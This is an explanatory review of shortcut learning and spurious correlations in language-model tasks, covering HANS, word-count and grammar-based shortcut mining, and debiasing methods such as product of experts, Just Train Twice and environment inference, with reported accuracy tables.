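# Finding unknown shortcuts in language-model tasks before removing them

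## What a shortcut is, and why finding it usually comes first

In machine learning, a shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in the available data but isn't what the task is about. A model that depends on a shortcut does well on data like its training data but makes mistakes when the cue no longer predicts the answer. Language models pick up shortcuts in many tasks, including classifying reviews, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and scoring other models' answers. Most methods for reducing this dependence require someone to identify the shortcut, but people usually don't know what it is for a new task.

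Wang, Sridhar and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, give an example from sentiment classification, which means deciding whether a text is favourable or unfavourable. A reviewer calls Steven Spielberg a great spinner of a yarn but says that this time the film didn't work. The classifier wrongly labels the review positive. Spielberg's name appeared mostly with positive labels in the training data, and Wang and colleagues attribute the mistake to the name. But the review also contains the word "great", so this one example doesn't establish which word was responsible. One could test this by replacing only Spielberg's name with another director's and checking whether the label changes. This replacement is a counterfactual edit, a minimal rewrite that changes one cue and is meant to leave the correct answer unchanged.

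In the example, the link between the name and the positive label is a spurious correlation, which exists in the dataset whether or not anyone trains a model on it. A trained model relies on the cue if changing the cue alone changes the output. Researchers use these terms loosely. Wang and colleagues treat "shortcut" and "spurious correlation" as synonyms, while *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) uses "shortcut" only when a model bases its decisions on the correlation. Under either usage, claims about the data and claims about the model need separate evidence.

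Ordinary testing does little to reveal shortcuts. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines them as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. The researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: go by shape, count the white pixels (the moons are smaller), or go by position. A test set drawn from the same source as the training set has the same pattern, so all three rules pass. The network had learned position, but the researchers discovered this only when they moved the shapes and its accuracy fell to random guessing.

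### Groups and worst-group accuracy

The usual way to make such a failure visible is to divide the test data into groups. A group is the set of examples that share a label and the presence or absence of a given cue. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Here is an invented test set of 10,000 film reviews and a classifier that leans on Spielberg's name:

| Group | Reviews | Correct | Accuracy |
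|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, names Spielberg | 970 | 970 | 100% |
| Negative, names Spielberg | 30 | 6 | 20% |
| Positive, no Spielberg | 4,500 | 4,320 | 96% |
| Negative, no Spielberg | 4,500 | 4,320 | 96% |
| All reviews | 10,000 | 9,616 | 96.2% |

The classifier that uses the shortcut has a slightly higher average accuracy than one that ignores the name and scores 96% in every group. Anyone choosing between the two by average accuracy would therefore pick the one that gets four out of five negative Spielberg reviews wrong.

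Real gaps tend to be less extreme. Some of the best-studied ones come from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a first sentence (the premise) entails a second (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or is neutral towards it. The standard training set is MultiNLI (MNLI), and crowd workers wrote many of its sentences. Negation words are a known problem because contradictions make up 76% of the training pairs with a negation word and 30% of those without, according to *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023). In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) divided the data into six groups by label and by whether a negation word was present. The smallest group, entailed pairs with a negation word, had 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples. BERT, a leading language model of the time, had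 an average accuracy of 82.5% on their test data and 65.7% on its worst group.

### HANS

Negation is a cue one can find by counting words. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, went after cues in sentence structure, and the test set they built, HANS, has been a fixture of the field since. They guessed that models trained on MNLI might follow three rules of thumb:

- Lexical overlap: the premise entails any hypothesis made of its own words. ("The doctor was paid by the actor" would entail "The doctor paid the actor".)
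- Subsequence: the premise entails any unbroken stretch of itself. ("The doctor near the actor danced" would entail "The actor danced".)
- Constituent: the premise entails any complete grammatical unit inside it. ("If the artist slept, the actor ran" would entail "The artist slept".)

The guess had a basis in the data. MNLI's training set contains 2,158 examples that fit the lexical overlap rule and 261 that contradict it. About half of those 261 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model could handle that half with a second rule about negation and keep the first rule.

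McCoy and colleagues generated the 30,000 sentence pairs in HANS from templates, with 10,000 pairs for each rule. The rule gives the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the other half. BERT scored 84% on the MNLI test set. On the HANS pairs where the correct answer is entailment, it scored between 95% and 99%. Where the correct answer is non-entailment, it scored 16% for lexical overlap, 4% for subsequence and 16% for constituent, when guessing would give 50%. The average over all six combinations of rule and correct answer is about 55%, which could be mistaken for random guessing, although BERT predicted entailment for nearly every pair.

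The difficulty of the HANS sentences does not alone explain BERT's lopsided errors. The sentences are somewhat hard, as crowd workers got 76% of a sample right, compared with 92% for MNLI in an earlier study. But the workers did about equally well on entailment (75%) and non-entailment (77%).

Those results are from 2019, on a model that is now very old, but the question still applies to newer models. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) combined the three HANS rules with cues from negation, position and style, and reported that large language models frequently relied on them. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (November 2026) tested how well current models hold up on MNLI items with corrupted text. The three most robust models held up better on items that a reader can solve from the hypothesis alone. That advantage reversed when the corruption removed function words such as "the" or "of".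 A model may therefore score well on a corrupted benchmark only because the corruption left the useful cues in place.

### Four questions

Work on shortcuts has to answer four questions, and it is easy to answer one and believe one has answered another.

1. Which cues predict the label in the data?
2. Which of those cues are illegitimate for the task?
3. Which of them does the trained model rely on?
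4. What should be done about it?

Counting can show which words predict a label, but not which of them are shortcuts. "Good" and "Spielberg" both predict a positive review, and no statistic of the dataset shows that only one of them is a legitimate cue. Steinmann and colleagues illustrate this with the task of sorting pictures of birds into waterbirds and landbirds. The water behind the bird is a spurious cue if the aim is to classify the bird by its features, but if the aim is to classify by habitat, the water is the relevant cue and the bird's features are spurious. Collecting more data doesn't always remove the correlation either. Waterbirds really do spend more time near water, so a larger, more careful sample would still contain it.

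Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, built the cleanest demonstration that training data can leave the second question open. Each of their training examples has two input numbers and an answer $y$, and the inputs are always $y-2$ and $y+2$. "Add two to the first number" fits every example perfectly, and so does "subtract two from the second". In terms of training loss,

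$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_{\text{true}}) \approx \mathcal{L}(\theta_{\text{spurious}}),$$

where $\theta_{\text{true}}$ is a model that follows the intended rule and $\theta_{\text{spurious}}$ one that follows the other. The two part ways only on inputs such as (17, 5), where the first rule gives 19 and the second gives 3. After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open language model, scored 65.3% when the first rule was the intended one and 34.7% when the second was. Someone has to say which rule is wanted, because the examples don't.

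The third question needs an experiment on the model. In MNLI, the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears as when it doesn't. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) points out that this figure alone does not show whether a BERT model trained on MNLI uses the word. Gao and colleagues ran an experiment that tests this kind of reliance. They fine-tuned the same Llama model to choose among five diagnoses from a written case. Some training cases included an early suggested diagnosis, which added no clinical evidence and was right 70% of the time. The model scored 65.8% on test cases without a suggestion and 37.0% when a misleading suggestion was added to the same evidence. Only the suggestion had changed, so the model was relying on it, whichever stage of training caused that reliance.

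### What the common remedies need to know

The fourth question gets most of the attention, and the most familiar answers to it take the first three as settled.

Rebalancing means adding or removing training examples until the cue no longer predicts the label. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to MNLI, about 8% of its original size, and retrained BERT. Its accuracy rose to 100% (rounded) on all six parts of HANS, with no loss on MNLI. But they could write the examples only because they already had the three rules and the templates. When they held some templates back, the results were less consistent. In one run, the training data contained passive sentences labeled non-entailment but no entailed ones, and BERT got 0% of the entailed passives right. It had probably learned that a passive premise means non-entailment, a new shortcut that the repair introduced.

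Group-weighted training changes what the model minimises. In the version that Sagawa and colleagues studied, called group DRO, training looks for the parameters

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \max_{g}\; \hat{\mathbb{E}}_{g}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big],$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on a text $x$ with label $y$, and $\hat{\mathbb{E}}_{g}$ averages it over the training examples in group $g$. The model thus works on whichever group it currently does worst on. With standard settings this barely helped on MultiNLI (66.4% on the worst group, against 65.7%), since a large network fits nearly every training example and leaves no group with a high loss to work on. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early, group DRO reached 77.7% on the worst group against 66.0% for ordinary training, and gave up 1.4 points of average accuracy. The catch is the letter $g$. Every training example needs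 a group, and these groups existed because earlier researchers had found the negation words. There is no reason to expect the same groups to protect against a cue that cuts across them.

Using counterfactual data also requires deciding in advance which features should not matter, though this is less obvious. In *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?*, Kannangara and Dutta (2026) had a language model rewrite each training example to vary surface features, including register, syntax, capitalisation and sentence length, while keeping the meaning and label the same. Their list of features is sensible, but they had to choose it before they could generate the data.

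Some methods try to remove a shortcut without finding it first. For example, *Just Train Twice* (2021) gives more weight to the examples that a first model gets wrong.

### Known and unknown shortcuts

The field therefore divides into two settings. In the known-shortcut setting, researchers start from a list of shortcuts. HANS and *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, which uses six preset types, both belong here. A model can pass every test on the list and still rely on a shortcut that isn't on it. In the unknown-shortcut setting, researchers have no list and must search the data or the model for candidates, a step called shortcut mining. Measurement is also harder, because worst-group accuracy can't be computed without a known cue to define the groups.

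Most real tasks fall in the second setting. Du, He and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, observe that language tasks may contain biases that even domain experts don't fully know, whereas the toy problems used to develop remedies typically contain a single known bias. They add that a model prevented from using some identified shortcuts may use others instead, and suggest this is one reason remedies had brought only limited gains. Bihani and Rayz (2024), in *Learning Shortcuts*, also list unknown dataset biases among the unsolved problems.

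Steinmann and colleagues call detection methods "a crucial prerequisite" for mitigation because many remedies rely on prior knowledge of the shortcut. Song, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, reach a similar view about in-context learning, where a model performs a task from instructions or examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. They find that most studies of in-context learning assume the types of shortcut are known, which may not be true for a new task. To find the shortcuts, they propose interpretability methods, which try to show what a model's output depends on. They acknowledge that some of these methods are very slow on large models, and that others need access to a model's internals that outside users don't have.

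Waiting for a better model instead of searching for shortcuts was reasonable for HANS, but it looks weaker as a general policy. Du and colleagues report that RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, did better on HANS with ordinary training than BERT did with special training against shortcuts. However, Song and colleagues cite several studies in which larger models were *more* prone to exploit shortcuts, and the Llama model that followed bad diagnostic suggestions is much newer than RoBERTa. Researchers also need a test like HANS to know that the better model is better, and someone had to think of the three rules before HANS could test for them.

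The surveys' claim that identification comes before mitigation is close to a truism in its weak form, because a remedy that takes a named shortcut as input can't start until someone has named the shortcut. The stronger version, which the cases should test, is that a search can find shortcuts nobody had listed, that experiments can confirm a model relies on them, and that removing them then works better than methods that never name a shortcut. This version could fail at any of those steps.

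## Counting words against labels in natural language inference data

The simplest way to search for unknown shortcuts is to count how often each word appears with each label. This works unusually well on natural language inference data because of how people wrote the examples. The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), released in 2015, has about 570,000 sentence pairs whose premises are photo captions. For each caption, crowd workers wrote one hypothesis that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. MNLI uses the same procedure with more varied premises.

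People who write many such sentences fall into habits. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, traced some of these habits to the workers' instructions, which gave the example of two dogs running through a field. The entailed sentence was "There are animals outdoors", the neutral one had puppies running to catch a stick, and the contradiction had the pets sitting on a couch. In the finished data, "animal" and "outdoors" are among the five strongest signs of entailment, and neutral hypotheses often state a purpose, as the stick sentence does. "Sleeping" is a sign of contradiction because it rules out almost anything a person might be doing in a photo. "Nobody" and "no" are also signs of contradiction, and so is "cat", probably because so many of the photos showed dogs.

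Gururangan and colleagues found these words with pointwise mutual information (PMI). For a word $w$ and a label $c$,

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,c) = \log\frac{p(w,c)}{p(w)\,p(c)},$$

where $p(w,c)$ is how often the word and the label occur together, and $p(w)$ and $p(c)$ are how often each occurs at all. The score is zero if they coincide no more than chance would predict. It equals $\log\big(p(c\mid w)/p(c)\big)$, so if half of the hypotheses with a word are contradictions, against a third of all hypotheses, the PMI is $\log 1.5$, or about 0.41. The weakness of this score is that a word that occurs once, in a contradiction, gets the highest score possible. To keep such words off the list, Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to every count before computing the scores.

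The same counting works for other features. In SNLI, the median neutral hypothesis has 9 words, while 60% of entailed ones have 7 or fewer. About 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. This difference reflects the lexical overlap rule that McCoy and colleagues later tested with HANS.

### Leaving out the premise

No single word predicts the label for much of the dataset. None of the top five contradiction words in SNLI occurs in more than 3.2% of contradictions. To measure the combined effect of all the cues, Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, using words and word pairs as features. The task makes no sense without a premise, so any accuracy above guessing has to come from how the workers wrote the hypotheses. The classifier scored 67.0% on SNLI and 53.9% on MNLI, compared with about 35% for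 always choosing the most common label.

The test still gives similar results. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, trained ELECTRA-Small, a compact relative of BERT, on SNLI. The model scored 89.4% with the premise and 61.6% without it, while always guessing the most common label would score 33.3%. Other models have reached 70% and 72% from the hypothesis alone. Because the score depends on the classifier, it is best read as a lower bound on how well the hypotheses alone can predict the labels.

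Much of what a hypothesis-only model learns is still individual words. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), a simple classifier given only single words and negation predicted with over 78% accuracy which hypotheses would make such a model confident.

Replacing the crowd workers with language models strengthened the shortcuts. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave the SNLI instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, all models from 2023. BERT predicted the label from the hypothesis alone with 86% to 96% accuracy, compared with 72% on SNLI. The generated text was very repetitive. The phrase "swimming in a pool" occurs more than 10,000 times in GPT-4's training set of about 134,000 pairs, and "swimming" appears with the contradiction label 92% of the time. A hypothesis-only BERT trained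 on the human-written SNLI scored 88% on GPT-4's sentences, higher than on SNLI itself, so GPT-4 apparently reproduced some of the patterns in the workers' writing.

A low score is harder to interpret than a high one. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset on Southeast Asian cultures, reports that two Gemma models fell to F1 scores of 21% to 29% without the premise, below the 33.3% expected from guessing, and presents this as evidence that the data are robust to simple artifacts. But "neutral" is the sensible answer when there is no premise, and a model that always gave it would have an average F1 of about 17% across three equally common labels. Ruling out writing habits requires a classifier trained on the dataset's own labels, so that it has had the chance to learn those habits.

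### From a ranking to a statistical test

PMI gives a ranking without saying where the list of suspicious words should end. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, replaced the ranking with a test. They start from an assumption about language: in a task that requires understanding, no single word should carry any information about the label. They call a task with this property a competency problem. If there are three equally common labels, each word in such a task should appear with each label a third of the time. The test measures how far a word departs from that:

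$$z = \frac{\hat{p}-p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of times the word occurs, $\hat{p}$ is the share of those occurrences with the label in question, and $p_0$ is the share expected if the word carries no information. Three invented words show how this differs from PMI, with $p_0 = 1/3$:

| Hypotheses with the word | Contradictions | Share | PMI | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 200 | 50% | 0.41 | 7.1 |
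| 40 | 20 | 50% | 0.41 | 2.2 |
| 20,000 | 7,000 | 35% | 0.05 | 5.0 |

A z of 2.2 would be significant if this were the only word tested. But among 20,000 tested words, more than 400 will exceed 2 by luck. The standard remedy, a Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, which raises the threshold to about 4.7 for an overall error rate of 5%. The first word passes easily. The second has the same PMI but fails because 20 out of 40 is too little evidence. The third passes although it barely predicts the label.

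Gardner and colleagues used a stricter error rate of 1% and tested 28,000 words in SNLI, which puts the score threshold near 5. A very large number of words still passed, many more than a PMI analysis would suggest. The words "for" and "to" have the two highest scores for the neutral label.

Whether "for" and "to" belong on the list depends on its purpose. They are real regularities, and a model could add up many such weak cues, but someone looking for shortcuts to fix would probably rather see "nobody" first. Román Jaimes had this problem with a variant of PMI that multiplies the score by the word's frequency. The top word pair for contradiction was "in the", which goes with that label 42% of the time. When he multiplied by the logarithm of the frequency instead, "nobody is" came first, and essentially all of its 1,784 occurrences were in contradictions. Both pairs are far over the z-test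 threshold (I get a z-score above 30 for "in the").

 Newer search methods, UNMASK among them, still use word counts as a baseline.

### Is every single-word correlation spurious?

On the competency view, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious, including the one between "amazing" and a positive review. A competent reader knows that "amazing" can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence, so they consider the whole text. Gardner and colleagues attribute the correlation to how people produce data. Suppose positive and negative reviews containing "amazing" start out equally common, and writers discard a fraction $r$ of the negative ones. Positive reviews then make up $1/(2-r)$ of those left, which is two thirds if writers discard half of the negative ones. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't change this share, but makes the bias easier to detect.

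Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replied with a toy example of food reviews in which people tend to like pizza and dislike sushi. Both "pizza" and "delicious" then predict a positive review. But swapping "pizza" for "sushi" in a sentence doesn't change its sentiment, while swapping "delicious" for "disappointing" reverses it. Balancing the foods across positive and negative reviews removes the correlation for "pizza" but not for "delicious". For "delicious" to be uninformative too, it would have to appear as often in negative reviews ("wasn't delicious") as in positive ones. For negations to be uninformative at the same time, exactly half of the reviews of each kind would have to contain one. Real text isn't balanced this way, so almost every word in it correlates with some label. Even in perfectly balanced data, the sentiment would still depend on "delicious", so a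 word's correlation with the label doesn't show whether the label depends on that word.

Eisenstein concludes that only knowledge of the task can separate the harmful correlations from the rest, and this seems right. Gardner and colleagues accept that "amazing" is useful to someone who only wants to classify real reviews accurately. Their claim is defensible as a standard for datasets meant to measure language understanding, but it is too broad to be a useful definition of a shortcut because it covers both "pizza" and "delicious".

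### What balancing can achieve

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that balancing away all single-word correlations fails to solve the problem even in principle. In their example, the training texts "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model can still memorise the four word pairs, and if it learns that "very good" is positive, it will get "not very good" wrong. Balancing the word pairs as well would mean giving each text both labels, which leaves nothing to learn.

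Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether there is a useful point between too little balancing and too much. They also doubt that every correlation should be removed. For example, people are usually happy to receive a gift, so a reader who knows nothing else about the situation should assume that the recipient is happy. They make an exception for social stereotypes. They would rather add training examples with negation, sarcasm and metaphor, and let models abstain when a text is ambiguous.

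The argument is convincing against balancing everything, but much weaker against balancing a cue that someone has already identified. Balancing a known cue can also go wrong. Gururangan and colleagues point out that deleting the contradictions that contain "no" creates a new artifact, because the word then appears mostly in neutral and entailed pairs.

Editing examples instead of deleting them has had mixed results. Gardner and colleagues examined hand-edited versions of two datasets. In BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about paragraphs, the edits changed the answer a little under half of the time for the typical word, and almost no word in the edited questions still predicted the answer. In a set of film reviews, the edits always reversed the label, and the edited reviews had as many predictive words as the originals. This is expected because a word that stays in place while the label flips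 becomes a cue for the opposite label.

Román Jaimes avoided that outcome by keeping each original example alongside its edited version. For examples containing the 20 top-ranked word pairs, a language model rewrote the premise so that the same hypothesis needed a different label. Each word pair then appeared equally often with conflicting labels. Training on both versions raised the share of test examples for which ELECTRA-Small classified both versions correctly from 63.5% to 81.0%. Its accuracy on ordinary SNLI data fell by only one point, to 88.4%, because the training also included fresh samples of the original data. Without them, it fell to 84.1%. These results are good evidence that counting can lead to a working remedy. But the test examples came from the same pipeline and the same ranking of word pairs, so the gain may not carry over to cues that the ranking missed.

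### Patterns that word counts miss

Many cues exist only in the relation between the two sentences. In SNLI, examples containing "the man" are labeled contradiction only 38% of the time. But if the premise is about a man and the hypothesis replaces him with a woman, the label is very probably contradiction.

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2022), in *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction*, searched for patterns like this by fitting a grammar to SNLI sentence pairs without using the labels. The grammar parses both sentences as one tree and matches up their parts, so it can represent a substitution (man/woman), a deletion or an added word. They then ranked fragments of the trees by how much information each gives about the label. The subject was replaced with its opposite in 1,235 training examples, and 91% of these were labelled contradiction. Of the examples that added an adjective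 such as "tall" or "sad", 72% were labelled neutral.

BERT's errors followed these patterns. It scored 96.9% on examples where the subject swap meant contradiction and 61.5% on the exceptions. To test the model more directly, Friedman and colleagues put opposite adjectives on unrelated nouns. In one example, two black dogs splash about in the premise and play with a white ball in the hypothesis. The right answer is "neutral", but BERT answered "contradiction" at least once in 71% of 281 such sets.

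They also tested a training method that received the grammar's patterns, which cut the error rate on added adjectives from 45.6% to 29.4%. Just Train Twice, which doesn't need a named shortcut, cut it to 39.3%. Neither method helped much on the opposite adjectives (68.7% and 69.7%, down from 71.1%), possibly because the training data contain so few counterexamples. The experiment had only three runs per method, but it gives some support to the idea that naming a shortcut helps to remove it.

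The grammar can miss shortcuts too. Parsing two sentences together takes so much computation that Friedman and colleagues had to leave out roughly the longest fifth of SNLI. Tone and formality are also spread over a whole text and may not show up in any single word or tree fragment.

Someone also has to read a longer list of patterns. *ShortcutLens* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents a visual tool for this. It searches single-sentence datasets for patterns made of one or two words, their parts of speech and the distance between them. A pattern can be as specific as "temple left" or as general as any noun followed by "left". For each pattern, the tool shows coverage (how many examples match) and productivity (the share of those with the most common label). It groups patterns with similar words, and users can click through to the matching sentences.

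One of the dataset's creators tried the method on SpaCE2021, a Chinese test of spatial reasoning where models had scored suspiciously well. The pattern of a noun followed by "left" matched 143 examples, 87% of which had the same label. Another pattern, "in two", looked meaningless until he read the sentences and saw that they were all variants of one original. A word count would have flagged "two" without explaining why. He decided that future versions should balance the labels within each group of variants.

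ShortcutLens also compares models' accuracy on the matching examples with their accuracy on the rest. Accuracy on the "left" examples in the test set was 96%. This is consistent with models using the pattern, but those examples might just be easy. The eight other experts whom Jin and colleagues interviewed liked the tool, and several also wanted to repair the data in it.

### From a pattern in the data to a shortcut in a model

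Even a perfect list of patterns would not show which ones are illegitimate. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, distinguish two properties that a count mixes together. A feature is necessary to the extent that replacing it would change the correct label, and sufficient to the extent that adding it would produce that label. "Spielberg" in a film review is neither, while "not" in a hypothesis is often necessary but rarely sufficient. A model should ignore "Spielberg" but needs to use "not", even though the two words could have identical counts.

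The distinction also affects how to test whether a model relies on a shortcut. Swapping the cue works for Spielberg's name, but removing "not" should often change the output, so a changed output doesn't show that the model relies on a shortcut. Testing words like "not" requires keeping the word and changing the text around it.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, did this for whole hypotheses. They picked 300 SNLI examples that simple models could solve, mostly from cues in the hypothesis, and rewrote each premise so that the correct label changed. A model that ignored the premise would repeat its old answer and be wrong. RoBERTa, trained on ordinary SNLI data, got about 73% right. So it did use the premise, even though a version trained without premises had scored 70% on the normal test set. But the paper's title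 overstates the result, since accuracy was only 42% when the edit turned a neutral pair into an entailed one. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covered more tasks and datasets, and found that some models still rely on part of the input, depending on the task and the data.

This changes how to read an earlier result from Gururangan and colleagues, who split the SNLI test set into easy examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. One of the best models of 2018 scored 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones, and they concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts. The models probably do rely on artifacts to some extent, but the hard examples may also be harder for other reasons, and a model could hardly score 72.7% on them without using the premise.

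Tests that change the context have a similar problem, because the new context may itself be difficult. Joshi and colleagues found that RoBERTa-large scored 56.2% on non-entailed pairs with high word overlap from HANS, but 93.6% on such pairs from MNLI. The HANS sentences contain constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as passives and "probably", so some failures that look like reliance on overlap may come from unfamiliar grammar.

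## Reducing shortcut use without naming the shortcut

Some researchers try to reduce shortcut use without first identifying the shortcut. They train a deliberately weak model, on the theory that it will learn the shortcuts and little else. They then train the model they want, giving less influence to the examples that the weak model already gets right. If this works as well as a remedy aimed at a named shortcut, there is little reason to search for shortcuts with word counts and grammars first.

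### A weak model in place of the shortcut

One way to make a model weak is to make it small. *Learning from others' mistakes* (Sanh, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) used BERT, with 110 million parameters, as the main model and TinyBERT, with 4 million, as the weak one. After both were trained on all of MNLI, TinyBERT reached 67% accuracy on ordinary MNLI examples, compared with 84% for BERT. On HANS, TinyBERT got 99.8% of the entailed pairs right but only 0.4% of the non-entailed pairs, so its predictions almost always followed word overlap.

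Sanh and colleagues then read 1,000 training examples that TinyBERT got wrong with high confidence. In 43% of them, it predicted contradiction for a hypothesis with a negation word. In another 43%, it predicted entailment for a pair that shared at least five words. These are the two best-known shortcuts in the dataset, and TinyBERT learned both without anyone specifying them. The researchers also noticed that it often predicted contradiction when the hypothesis contained a word like "dull" or "boring", which was not on their list. A weak model's mistakes can therefore help with shortcut mining too, though Sanh and colleagues did not follow up on this candidate.

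The other way is to train a normal model on very little data. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, trained BERT on 2,000 of MNLI's 392,000 examples. They had first tried the idea on a planted shortcut. They added a number to 30% of the hypotheses, and the number usually matched the label. Early in training, BERT scored 100% on test examples whose number matched the label and almost 0% on those whose number didn't, because it had learned to use the number before it learned much about the sentences.

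The choice of sample seems to matter little. Ten weak models trained on different samples scored 79–85% on examples that word overlap alone can solve and 56–59% on the rest. *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training* (Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues, 2021) uses the main model's own shallow layers as the weak model, instead of a separate model, and trains both at once.

### Product of experts

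A common way to use the weak model is to multiply its probabilities by the main model's and rescale the result so that it sums to one:

$$p_{\text{comb}}(y\mid x)=\frac{p_{\text{main}}(y\mid x)\,p_{\text{weak}}(y\mid x)}{\sum_{y'}p_{\text{main}}(y'\mid x)\,p_{\text{weak}}(y'\mid x)}.$$

This method is called a product of experts. Training raises the two models' combined probability of the right label, but it changes only the main model because the weak one is frozen. At test time, the main model makes predictions without the weak one.

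Suppose the main model gives each of two labels a probability of 0.5. In ordinary training, the error signal is the gap between 1 and the probability of the right label, so it is 0.5. If the weak model gives the right label 0.9, the combined probability is $0.45/(0.45+0.05)=0.9$ and the error signal falls to 0.1, so the main model learns little from this example. If the weak model gives the right label only 0.1, the error signal rises to 0.9. To bring the combined probability up to 0.9, the main model would then have to give the right label almost 0.99 by itself.

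Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods*, set out when this gives the right answer. Let $b$ be the shortcut cues in an input and $s$ the legitimate ones, and assume that the two are independent once the label is known. Then

$$P(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\frac{P(y\mid b)\,P(y\mid s)}{P(y)}.$$

If the labels are equally common and the weak model has learned exactly $P(y\mid b)$, the main model learns $P(y\mid s)$, which is what the task requires.

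Sanh and colleagues got these accuracies in 2020, averaged over six runs:

| Training of BERT | MNLI | HANS, entailment | HANS, non-entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5% | 98.1% | 26.7% |
| Product of experts | 81.4% | 81.1% | 56.4% |
| Product of experts plus ordinary loss | 83.3% | 94.5% | 41.4% |

The model gained 30 points on the non-entailed pairs but lost 17 points on the entailed ones. Its accuracy over all of HANS rose from about 62% to 69%. Part of the change is that the model predicts entailment less often.

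Utama and colleagues most directly compared naming the shortcut with not naming it. They tested three training methods that need a weak model, including product of experts. In the named version, the weak model used hand-made features of word overlap. In the unnamed version, it was the BERT trained on 2,000 examples. Ordinary BERT scored 61.5% on HANS, the named versions 67.9% to 69.2%, and the unnamed versions 67.7% to 68.6%. Naming the shortcut gave almost no advantage, even though HANS tests for reliance on word overlap.

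They also tried one of the three methods on four other inference datasets. The named version changed accuracy by between −0.6 and +1.4 points, and the unnamed version by between +0.4 and +3.0. This may be because the small-sample model picks up several shortcuts at once, while the hand-made one covers only word overlap. The differences are small, and the HANS scores for the named versions come from earlier papers, not new runs. Still, this is probably the best evidence that one doesn't have to identify shortcuts first. It conflicts with the grammar experiment by Friedman and colleagues, where a method that was given the pattern beat Just Train Twice.

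Product of experts was still in use in 2026. UNMASK compares training on groups mined from the data with methods that don't require a named shortcut.

### Learning from a first model's mistakes

*Just Train Twice* (JTT) uses the first model's errors more bluntly:

1. Train a model in the ordinary way, but stop early.
2. Collect the training examples that it gets wrong.
3. Train a second model on all the data, with each collected example repeated a fixed number of times.

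As with group DRO, stopping early matters, because a fully trained network would leave almost no errors to collect.

Environment inference takes a longer route. An environment is a part of the data in which a cue has its own strength of connection to the label. For example, Spielberg's name might go with a positive review 95% of the time on one website and 60% of the time on another, while "a waste of two hours" goes with a negative review on both. Invariant learning looks for a representation $\Phi$ of the input that has the same relation to the label in every environment:

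$$\mathbb{E}[y\mid\Phi(x)=h,\,e_1]=\mathbb{E}[y\mid\Phi(x)=h,\,e_2]\quad\text{for all } h.$$

A representation that includes the director's name would fail this condition. Normally someone has to supply the environments. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, infer them from the data instead:

1. Train a reference model in the ordinary way.
2. Freeze it, and divide the training examples into two environments so that the condition above fails as badly as possible for the reference model.
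3. Train a new model to do well in both environments, using invariant learning or group DRO.

If the reference model relies only on Spielberg's name, the second step puts the reviews where the name predicts the correct label into one environment and the reviews where it predicts the wrong label into the other. The new model then can't do well in both environments by using the name.

Both methods have results on CivilComments, a dataset for judging whether online comments are toxic. Mentions of certain groups, such as Muslims or LGBTQ people, correlate with toxicity in the training data, so models tend to flag harmless comments that mention them. These are the worst-group accuracies from 2020 and 2021, on BERT and a smaller relative of it:

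| Dataset and method | Ordinary training | Without group labels in training | Group DRO, with group labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI, JTT | 67.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments, JTT | 57.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% |
| CivilComments, environment inference | 61.6% | 67.0% | 69.8% |

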